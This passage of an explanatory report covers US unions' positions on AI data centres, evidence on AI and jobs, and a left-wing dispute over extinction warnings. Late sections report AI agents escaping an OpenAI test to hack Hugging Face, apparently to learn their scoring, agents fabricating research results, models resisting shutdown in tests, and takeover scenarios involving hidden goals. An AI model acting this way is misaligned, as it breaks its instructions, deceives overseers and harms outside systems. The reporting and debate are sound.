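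The convention took a much softer line on data centres. Delegates demanded that companies use union labour and pay their share of energy and water costs, Bloomberg Law reported. State leaders at the convention told Axios they did not support a moratorium (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). The federation's president, Liz Shuler, agreed that month that AI needed guardrails but said "we just don't think that a moratorium is the way to get there". Nelson thought the resolution fell short.

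The AFL-CIO cannot easily claim a say over whether companies develop AI while opposing a pause on the data centres they need to develop it. Its compromise does keep the federation together, and rules on how AI is used would protect workers from existing models, which a construction ban would not. But the compromise may weaken the AFL-CIO's bargaining position. A federation with the power to delay data centres could demand worker protections in return for letting them go ahead, and the AFL-CIO has given up that leverage by opposing a pause.

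The table shows where some national unions stood on a moratorium or other limits in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law and Labor Notes.

| Union | Main membership | Position |
|---|---|---|
| IBEW | Electricians | Against bans; wants labour standards for the projects |
| American Federation of Teachers | Teachers | Does not support a moratorium; wants safeguards on AI |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Cabin crew | President wants a slowdown; had not formally endorsed the federal moratorium bill by June |
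| OPEIU | Office workers | Wants limits on data centres |
| National Nurses United | Nurses | Endorsed the federal moratorium bill |

Jamie Brown, one of the presidents of the nurses' union, accuses hospital executives of using AI to justify unsafe staffing levels, override nurses' judgement and keep staff under surveillance. The union's main fear is not that machines will replace every nurse.

### The teachers' union

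Construction jobs cannot directly explain the position of the American Federation of Teachers, because few of its nearly 2 million members build data centres. In 2025 it announced that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would put $23 million into a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York, which trains teachers to use AI. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, wants to put "teachers in the driver's seat" and says no technology can replace the connection between a teacher and a child.

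Weingarten appeared with Sanders when he called for a moratorium on data centres, but later said that her union was asking only for "protections and safeguards". "At this point, we are deferring to the AFL-CIO," she said. One of her union's affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, had endorsed the moratorium.

Critics suspect that the companies' money has influenced the union. Lois Weiner, a writer and teacher union activist, told Truthout that leaders had made these decisions "without informed debate with union members", and that unions should challenge the idea that AI is inevitable. Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and an officer of one of the union's California branches, thinks the union has spent too much effort helping teachers adapt to AI and too little organising them. Roy Bahat, the investor who first proposed the academy, gave the critics another reason to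 worry when he wrote that its lessons might apply to "other occupations".

The money may have made the union friendlier to AI companies, but Weingarten's position on the moratorium is poor evidence of that. The AFL-CIO took the same position under pressure from construction unions, and her stated reason, loyalty to the federation, is enough to explain her decision. The academy's courses would be better evidence, because a union that depended on AI companies for its training would find it awkward to teach members when to refuse their products.

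### What residents voted against

The most effective opponents of data centres have been the people who live near them. In November 2026, voters passed 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict the projects, by Labor Notes' count. New York had imposed the first statewide moratorium in July. Even Texas, whose Republican governor had long courted data centres, paused new connections to its grid pending an audit. Surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in March to 61 per cent in July, according to Jacobin. An August poll by Heatmap put it at 75 per cent.

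These votes are weak evidence that the public wants to protect jobs from AI. Residents mention layoffs, but also electricity bills, water, air pollution and noise, and the result of a ballot measure doesn't show which concern drove the vote. Spotlight PA (2026) counted more than 800 groups opposing some 1,500 planned data centres across 49 states, and found separate fights with motives that differ from place to place. Pollsters also ask about data centres near people's homes. Moving a project to another county would satisfy someone worried about noise, but wouldn't help someone worried about being replaced.

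Some unions share the residents' concerns. A resolution at the August convention of AFSCME, a union of public employees, warned about the pressure data centres put on water utilities (AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026)). Local unions of teachers, hotel staff and home care workers have joined coalitions against data centres, often because tax breaks for the companies drain public budgets.

Lerner wants the rest of the labour movement to join them, arguing that unions have grown fastest as part of a larger movement. He may be right that unions would gain members and allies, but companies can meet many of the residents' demands without protecting any office jobs. Hutsell suggests requiring data centres to supply their own power, hire trained local workers and meet environmental standards. That could hold down household bills and would give boilermakers more power plants to build. It could also increase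 air pollution, since many of the new plants would burn gas. According to Labor Notes, the gas plants proposed for data centres would nearly double the number of gas plants in the country.

Developers have begun to offer money to local communities. In Maryland, a company planning a 2,100-acre data centre promised a record $110 million for local schools and amenities, but local politicians shelved the plan under pressure from activists. None of the money was meant for workers whom the data centre's AI might replace, most of whom would live elsewhere.

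## Critics who accept today's AI but doubt large further jumps

Whether a pause on data centres would protect workers depends on how much AI must still improve before it takes their jobs. One loose group of critics thinks it doesn't need to improve at all. Unlike some critics on the left, they accept that today's AI is useful, and they think employers can already do plenty of harm with it. But they doubt that it is about to leap to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks.

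These critics have no organisation or common programme. They include Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and technology activist; Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a sympathetic history of the Luddites; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whom the Carnegie paper counted among the "patient". Doctorow and Merchant write as allies of workers, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not and have criticised some of the limits that unions want.

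### Three separate doubts

Someone who expects no great leap may believe any of three things, and evidence against one of them can leave the others untouched.

The simplest form of this doubt is that AI's capability will level off. According to Tawil, the patient expect basic limitations in current methods to hold back progress. Doctorow has long compared the hope for superintelligence to breeding faster and faster horses in the expectation that one will give birth to a locomotive. On this view, a program that predicts text can get very good at it without becoming a mind. The comparison assumes the point in dispute because, unlike with horses and locomotives, people don't agree on what language models lack and could never acquire.

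Others believe that AI will keep getting more capable but that workplaces will adopt it slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect the last step to trail the first by decades. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the hospital software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms.

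Doctorow doubts that AI agents will become as common as their sellers predict, according to *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI* (2026), Washington Monthly's review of his latest book. These agents carry out tasks such as shopping on a person's behalf, and he is doubtful partly because companies won't let outsiders freely collect their prices.

These critics also believe that progress on tasks a computer can check will not carry over to open-ended ones. Developers improve a model partly by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This is cheap when software can check the attempts, for example by running a set of tests on a program, but slow and expensive when an expert needs a week to decide whether a piece of research was worth doing. AI could therefore improve quickly at mathematics and programming while remaining mediocre at management or history.

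### The salesman and the minder

Doctorow's best-known line about work is that AI can't do a person's job, but the people selling it can convince the boss to replace that person anyway. He blames AI companies and their investors at least as much as the boss. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that a boss who replaces a worker with AI will keep half of the saved wages and the AI company will get the rest. Some of the advertising is about this blunt, with billboards in San Francisco urging employers to stop hiring humans, according to Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026).

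Many of the people who keep their jobs become what Doctorow calls "reverse centaurs". A centaur is someone who gets help from a machine, such as a lawyer who has a chatbot format a brief, while a reverse centaur helps the machine and has to work at its pace. Doctorow's example is a psychotherapist who watches 20 chatbot therapy sessions at once, ready to step in if the software tells a patient to kill themselves. The therapist cannot really help 20 patients, but is there to take the blame when one comes to harm.

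Merchant likewise focuses on management. He attributes the AI jobs crisis more to executives' decisions than to increasingly capable machines. In his account, these executives want to cut labour costs and tighten their control, and they use AI as the means or the excuse.

Despite all this, Doctorow expects no mass unemployment. The two positions are compatible if AI mainly harms the quality of jobs, or if employers who fire people find they need many of them back. But his slogan depends on AI being unable to do the job, which becomes false for more jobs as models improve. It also assumes the boss has been fooled, when a boss who knows the AI is worse may still have good reason to buy it.

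### When a worse machine pays

In a hypothetical call centre, a call costs the employer $4 if a person answers it and $0.50 if an AI does. The AI makes more mistakes. Each extra mistake costs the employer $10 in refunds and repeat calls, and costs the customer $20 in lost time and unresolved charges.

The AI saves $3.50 a call, or $350 per hundred calls. If each mistake costs $10, the employer saves money until the AI gets 35 more calls in every hundred wrong than a person would. If people get 5 calls in a hundred wrong, the AI can get almost 40 wrong and still be cheaper.

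| Extra mistakes per 100 calls | Employer's gain | Customers' loss | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $250 | $200 | $50 gain |
| 15 | $200 | $300 | $100 loss |
| 35 | $0 | $700 | $700 loss |
| 50 | $150 loss | $1,000 | $1,150 loss |

From about 12 extra mistakes to 35, the employer profits from replacing workers even though the employer and customers together are worse off. If the employer can stop paying refunds and also shift its own $10 onto customers, replacement is profitable at any error rate. This could happen without a breakthrough, as long as the machine is cheap and not too bad and customers cannot easily leave. Competition matters a great deal because when customers can switch companies, annoying them costs the employer money.

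Acemoglu has studied the same problem for whole economies. A machine that makes a task much cheaper can create enough new demand to replace the jobs it removes, but one that brings only a slight saving creates little demand. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call the second case "so-so" automation. Standard examples include automated customer service and supermarket checkout kiosks.

If Acemoglu is right, workers as a group may have more to fear from mediocre AI than from excellent AI, at least while people still do some tasks better than machines. A plateau in AI progress would be no comfort to them, because it could leave employers with many machines that are only just worth buying.

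In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks he expected employers to automate profitably, about 4.6 per cent, by the average saving on those tasks, about 14 per cent. Both inputs came from studies of models that are now long out of date, and both rise as AI improves, so his method is still more useful than his estimate.

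Acemoglu thinks developers could have chosen a better goal. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) called the pursuit of autonomous machines that outperform people "both unproductive and dangerous", and said it tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. The paper favoured AI that adds to what people can do together. This objection concerns the direction of AI development and does not depend on how capable AI can become.

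### Klarna, call centres and Yale

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual test case for Doctorow's slogan. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

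Klarna moved some calls back to people after finding that mistakes were more expensive than it had assumed. Many critics took this as proof that the AI could not do the job, but it is better evidence for the cost example. Klarna never withdrew the assistant, which by late 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents by the company's count. Siemiatkowski compared the new human jobs to driving for Uber, with remote staff working flexibly, so some of the work came back in a less secure form. All the figures are Klarna's, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of this time, so it had reason to impress investors with its savings.

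Across the whole industry, the decline in employment is small but steady. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, found that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The latest eight quarterly readings were each lower than a year earlier, the only such declines among 70 readings since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT appeared they stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing.

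TP, one of the largest call-centre operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme of AI and cost-cutting. The head of its rival TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. Revelio Labs found that among call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8 per cent move to better-paid work in fields such as technical support or software. Half of those who change jobs take other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

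By contrast, Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes overseas call-centre employment as still rising fast, and quotes the economist Torsten Slok's view that AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). These findings conflict less than they seem to, because companies can move calls from Ohio to Manila while the world total falls, and the Philippine figure includes many kinds of office work besides answering phones. Still, if AI could already do this job well and cheaply, employment would probably have fallen by far more than 5.3 per cent in nearly three years.

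A dispute at Yale University shows how an employer can shed jobs without dismissing anyone. In 2024 Yale committed $150 million over five years to AI, some of which paid for Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. UNITE HERE Local 34, a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers there, published a report in October 2026 on what it calls "passive automation". According to *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026), when people retire or quit, managers leave their posts empty and expect the remaining staff to cope with the help of AI. One member told a rally that she now does work that three people used to do.

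Tamera Sternberger, who used to spend weeks writing and revising appeals to donors, said her managers now produce nearly all of that text by prompting an AI. She spends her days moving equipment and setting up rooms. Her case does not fit Doctorow's slogan, because AI took over the skilled part of her job and does it well enough to satisfy her managers.

The union says Yale ignored a 2022 agreement that requires 90 days' notice of technology likely to change members' work substantially, and it has filed a grievance. Yale says that using AI is voluntary. The union published its report during contract talks, so it had a motive to interpret the situation as bleakly as possible, and universities leave posts empty for many reasons. But the method the report describes would suit an employer very well, because nobody receives severance pay and a ban on layoffs doesn't apply. If the AI makes mistakes,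 much of the burden falls on the overworked colleague who corrects them.

### The missing young workers

If many employers were doing what the union accuses Yale of doing, national statistics would show few layoffs but also few new hires. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most detailed American study, finds roughly this pattern. It uses ADP payroll records from January 2021 to June 2026 for a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then compares employment by age.

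They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others. The shortfall of 21 is 19 per cent of 110, which is the study's headline figure. This is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs, and nearly half of it reflects growth in the less exposed occupations. A year earlier the same measure was 15 per cent.

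The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. It appears mostly where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it more as an aid, employment has held steady or risen, especially for experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

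The study's authors stress that it does not prove AI caused any of this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represents large firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI diagnosis flawed in a critique of an earlier version. Higher interest rates are a popular alternative explanation, since borrowing costs rose steeply in 2022 and firms that borrow less also hire less. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the authors exclude technology firms or adjust for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and Britain.

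In the well-known Danish study *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records. They found that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours in any of the occupations. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker.

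Together, these studies count against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. They fit fairly well with slow adoption in which the first losses fall on people without jobs. That is awkward for unions, because people who were never hired cannot file a grievance or vote on a contract.

### Has progress levelled off?

Recent evidence weakens the claim that AI would stop improving. METR, an independent evaluator, had staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure how fast the company's models were improving. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the report, on the ground that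 it could help rival developers.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The size of the acceleration is therefore very uncertain, but even 1.1 means that progress got faster, whereas a plateau would give a figure close to zero.

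Mathematics gives more public evidence. AI solved several famous open problems in 2026, and in November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research unnerved many people in the industry.

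None of this rules out a plateau later, since every technology stops improving eventually. But anyone who expects one soon needs a reason why it should begin now. Saying that the models are only predicting text doesn't provide one, because that was just as true before these results and the models achieved them anyway.

### Work that is hard to check

The doubt about AI's ability to do open-ended work has held up much better than the idea of a plateau. The evidence against a plateau comes from proofs, which are hard to find but which a computer can check step by step, and from the METR estimate, which concerns well-specified tasks. Critics who doubt AI's ability to do open-ended work expect it to succeed at tasks like these.

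Several groups tested AI agents on open-ended research in 2026. The most direct test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

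*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a broader trial with scientists at American national laboratories. Each scientist supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

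Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one people had recently devised. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye, 2026).

Epoch also tests models on its own office work, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and marks them as it would an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham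 and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the leading models averaged 65 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks, which gives little sign of a fixed limit.

OpenAI's figures for its own research show the same unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. OpenAI says humans are still central to developing AI.

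These tests are small, and most require an agent to finish a whole project alone, which few junior employees could do either. One result also makes the distinction between the two kinds of work less clear. OpenAI built a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and each task took professionals seven hours on average. Tawil reports that on 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated the output of a March 2026 model at least as good as a professional's 83 per cent of the time. No computer could have marked that work. But someone had already decided what the task was and what the finished product should look like, which is the hard part of many jobs.

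This protects some workers more than others. A researcher who chooses which questions to pursue is safer than a bookkeeper whose accounts must balance. The journalist Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's claim that AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision, not even a translator's. Even if this is true, if one translator can supervise the work that five used to do, employers can cut four jobs without fully automating any of them.

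In the call-centre example, the employer knew what each mistake cost. But a manager who can't tell a sound report from a plausible fake, such as the fabricated results in Welleck's trial, will underestimate the mistakes and replace people too eagerly, which is close to what Doctorow says the salesman is counting on.

### Fast models and slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument no longer depends on slow AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They call advanced AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, citing the two rejected papers, which came from their own testing project. They expect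 the pace of social change to be set by how fast people and organisations can adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that the delay comes from clinical trials, which last for years, rather than from discovering drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic but think the conversation should start from that point and ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

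They object to two groups of critics. One treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and makes technology fit around them. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, so they would presumably oppose the Teamsters' demand for a person in every cab. The other group, which includes some of the industry's fiercest opponents, concentrates on slowing the technology. They think these opponents share the AI companies' belief that nothing will hold superintelligence back once it exists. They accept that delay can provide useful time, but not that preserving the status quo should be the goal.

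These critics attribute the delay to institutions, which makes their position much harder to refute with a new model. The position is also less reassuring to workers, because unions, licensing rules and contract clauses are among the institutions that slow AI down. If screenwriters and dockworkers stopped resisting because they had heard that adoption would be slow, adoption would speed up. The delay can also end suddenly. An old insurer may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a new one can start with hardly any staff and take its customers. Tawil lists competition from such firms among the reasons the alarmed expect rapid layoffs.

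### What the doubts mean for extinction

People who expect AI to level off near its present abilities have little reason to fear superintelligence, because they don't expect anyone to build it. They can strongly oppose layoffs and surveillance while ignoring warnings of human extinction, without contradicting themselves. They might still worry about people misusing today's models, but that is a different danger from losing control of a far more capable one. After the results of 2026, though, expecting a plateau is a weak reason to dismiss those warnings so confidently.

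Slow adoption does not remove the fear of losing control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations would not hand important decisions to an AI system until it had proved reliable in less important ones. This is a good reason to expect caution from hospitals and banks, but a poor reason to expect it from the companies that build AI, which adopt it faster than anyone. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though it called this very uncertain. A developer could lose control of a powerful system in its own laboratory while most offices were still deciding whether to buy an older one. So even if a critic is right that bookkeepers will keep their jobs for another ten years, it does not follow that humanity is safe for that long.

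oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, suspects that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

The doubt about open-ended work bears more directly on extinction risk. Many people who fear superintelligence expect AI to reach it by taking over AI research, with each generation of models designing a better one. If agents cannot choose good questions or recognise a promising result, people will have to keep doing so, and progress will be closer to human speed. The rejected papers and Epoch's experiment support this argument. METR's findings suggest it is incomplete, because AI appears to have sped up research a great deal while people still supplied the ideas. The two sides disagree about how far this speed-up can go before a shortage of good ideas stops it. METR's *Review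 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

People who fear extinction from AI may find Doctorow's idea of the reverse centaur more useful than his forecasts. Many plans for keeping AI under control rely on a person who watches the system and can stop it. The therapist with 20 chat windows nominally has that role, as did the safety driver looking at a phone in Arizona. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review by someone who had just taken a course on AI safety, adopts the idea but rejects Doctorow's cynicism about the safety movement. A union that bargains for a limit on how many chats one therapist must watch would be protecting a job and also giving the therapist a real chance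 to notice when the machine goes wrong.

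## The dispute on the left over whether extinction warnings are hype

Some on the left doubt that AI will leap to superintelligence and also attack warnings of human extinction, arguing that they flatter AI companies and distract from the people those companies already harm. Others on the left think the danger is real and that socialists who laugh at it are making a serious mistake. The argument peaked in September 2026, much of it in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine.

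### What set off the argument

In July 2026 AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents got onto the internet, worked together and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and their instructions forbade them to use the web. METR, the independent evaluator, found that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Anthropic and Meta later admitted that their models had also got into outside systems during testing. Phillips treats these as similar escapes, but Anthropic said it had connected its models to the internet by mistake after telling them they were in a simulation.

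Early in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at the company, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Sanders took this as support, saying that even the people who build AI concede it "could threaten the future of humanity", according to Common Dreams.

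Several left-wing writers were sceptical of the extinction risk. Richard Seymour, a British socialist, called it "100 percent bullshit" on X, and Nathan Robinson, who publishes an American magazine, asked how it was supposed to happen. The dispute had been growing for months. In May, Bender and Hanna (2026) had devoted one of their podcast episodes, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to what they called Sanders's "descent into doomerism". The episode came after Sanders hosted a panel with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

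### How a warning can help the company it accuses

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that a chatbot will soon outthink every human is also telling investors that the chatbot is worth a lot of money.

Seymour applied the idea to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). In his account, "the risk is the justification" for continuing to build something with a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, because if conscientious people don't build it with proper safeguards, worse people will build it without them. On this reasoning, the greater the danger, the stronger the case for funding the conscientious company.

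*Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), an article in the Trotskyist newspaper Workers Vanguard, adds a political motive for the warnings. Some heads of AI companies had recently called for regulation and a slower pace, along with tighter export restrictions against Chinese companies. The newspaper concludes that these executives want rules to protect them from foreign rivals and smaller competitors, and that talk of extinction persuades the public to leave the technology to experts, meaning the executives themselves.

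These are plausible accounts of who gains. But calling a warning "criti-hype" doesn't show that it is wrong. Hype means exaggeration, so someone has to show that the warning exaggerates before the label applies.

Critics who call extinction warnings hype usually mean that the warnings are false, that the people giving them don't believe them, and that the warnings distract the public from present harms. Each of these claims could be true without the others, since a sincere person can be mistaken and an accurate warning can still distract from present harms.

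### "So-called" artificial intelligence

The best-known critics of the warnings are Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist. The cover of their book *The AI Con* (2025) promises to expose "bogus claims" about "so-called" artificial intelligence. They reject much more than the extinction warnings. According to Phillips, they consider AI an elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents facts and citations. Bender and her co-authors had earlier called such a program a "stochastic parrot" because it pieces together likely patterns of words without understanding them.

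This sets them apart from critics such as Cory Doctorow, who accept that today's AI is useful and doubt only the leap. It also makes their position easier to test, and evidence from 2026 weakens its stronger claim. AI's mathematical proofs are hard to reconcile with the word "autocomplete", though the fabricated results in Welleck's trial support the complaint that AI makes things up.

Martin Hart-Landsberg takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for a socialist journal. He argues that systems built on statistical prediction cannot lead to general intelligence, and that AI agents inherit their faults. He expects no "jobs apocalypse" and regards the threat of one as a newer sales pitch that companies adopted when the promise of abundance became less persuasive. Much of his evidence comes from business, including a 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study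 in which 95 per cent of organisations got no return from AI, and a survey of executives in four countries, ending in January 2026, in which over 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity.

Those figures are good evidence that companies had been slow to profit from AI. But a firm can fail to profit from a capable system by using it badly, and the figures cover models from a year or more ago, so they are poor evidence about what AI can become.

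Hart-Landsberg still thinks AI hurts workers, as do others in this camp. In LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer argues that employers use the threat of replacement to make people accept harder work, lower pay and less security. Employers can make this threat even if the AI doesn't work, as long as staff believe it does. Some firms that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. Scherer therefore wants policymakers to reject the story of all-powerful AI. He thinks the bursting of an investment bubble is the larger danger to jobs.

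If Scherer is right, warnings of mass unemployment can be criti-hype too. When the head of an AI company predicts that half of all entry-level office jobs will disappear, he is also advertising to employers who want to cut those jobs. A union that repeats the forecast to rally its members may frighten them into accepting a worse contract. But the forecast may be correct, and members who dismissed it would then have bargained for the wrong things. Workers Vanguard does not take Scherer's position. It treats talk of extinction as self-serving but accepts that AI threatens white-collar jobs and, together with robotics, factory and trucking jobs.

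Hagen Blix, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, thinks the argument about hype is a side issue. Calling something hype is a technical claim that it doesn't work as advertised. Blix considers AI a series of political projects as well as a technology, and writes that if all the hype vanished, "hardly any problem would be solved". This is a useful correction for anyone who argues against AI at work because it makes mistakes, as the Politico reporters partly did.

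### Are the warnings false?

Seymour gives the most careful argument that extinction warnings are hype. He first describes the theory he is attacking, which he traces to Nick Bostrom. In this theory, a machine can become very capable without becoming ethical. During training it may pick up a goal that nobody intended, such as avoiding being switched off, and it then has a reason to hide that goal until it is strong enough to act. It could then copy itself to other computers, take over laboratories or weapons, or pay people to do what it needs.

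He objects to the word "goal". He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. It is a fixed mathematical function that runs when somebody uses it, with no inner life and no continued existence between uses. Researchers may describe it as wanting something because this helps them predict what it will do. But he thinks they then start treating their description as a real cause inside the machine, one that can produce further goals such as gaining power.

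The objection identifies a real weakness. Stories about AI takeover often depend on a model having a stable wish to survive, but resisting shutdown in a few tests does not show that a model has one, let alone a plan that it will conceal for years.

But this does not show that the systems are safe. A chess program has no inner life either, and it will still take a queen left undefended. The danger depends on what a system reliably does, whatever we call the cause. In an agent, software calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and lets it use tools, so a course of action can continue for days even though the model itself never changes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in large numbers to pursue something their instructions ruled out. That is hard to reconcile with Seymour's view that any goals in an AI merely reflect its designers' purposes, although the attack was also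 very far from causing human extinction.

Robinson's question about the mechanism is also fair, because a danger that nobody can describe in detail deserves less confidence than one with a known route, such as nuclear war. But people who fear superintelligence expect it to find methods that humans haven't thought of, so the lack of an agreed method only slightly weakens their case.

Phillips concedes that the left has reasons to be suspicious. Silicon Valley recently oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to tiny black holes at a particle accelerator, proved wrong. But he points out that the boy who cried wolf did eventually face a real wolf. False alarms are dangerous because they make people ignore a real alarm. Failed prophecies are also weaker evidence than they look, since nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy of extinction.

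Phillips also cites people outside the industry. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about AI's risk to the banking system, and Britain's AI Security Institute now concentrates on cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips says readers need not find extinction especially plausible to conclude that AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit, and he is persuasive on that more modest claim. But people could recover from a banking crisis set off by AI, disastrous as it would be, so Bailey's warning does little to support Hubinger's 10 per cent.

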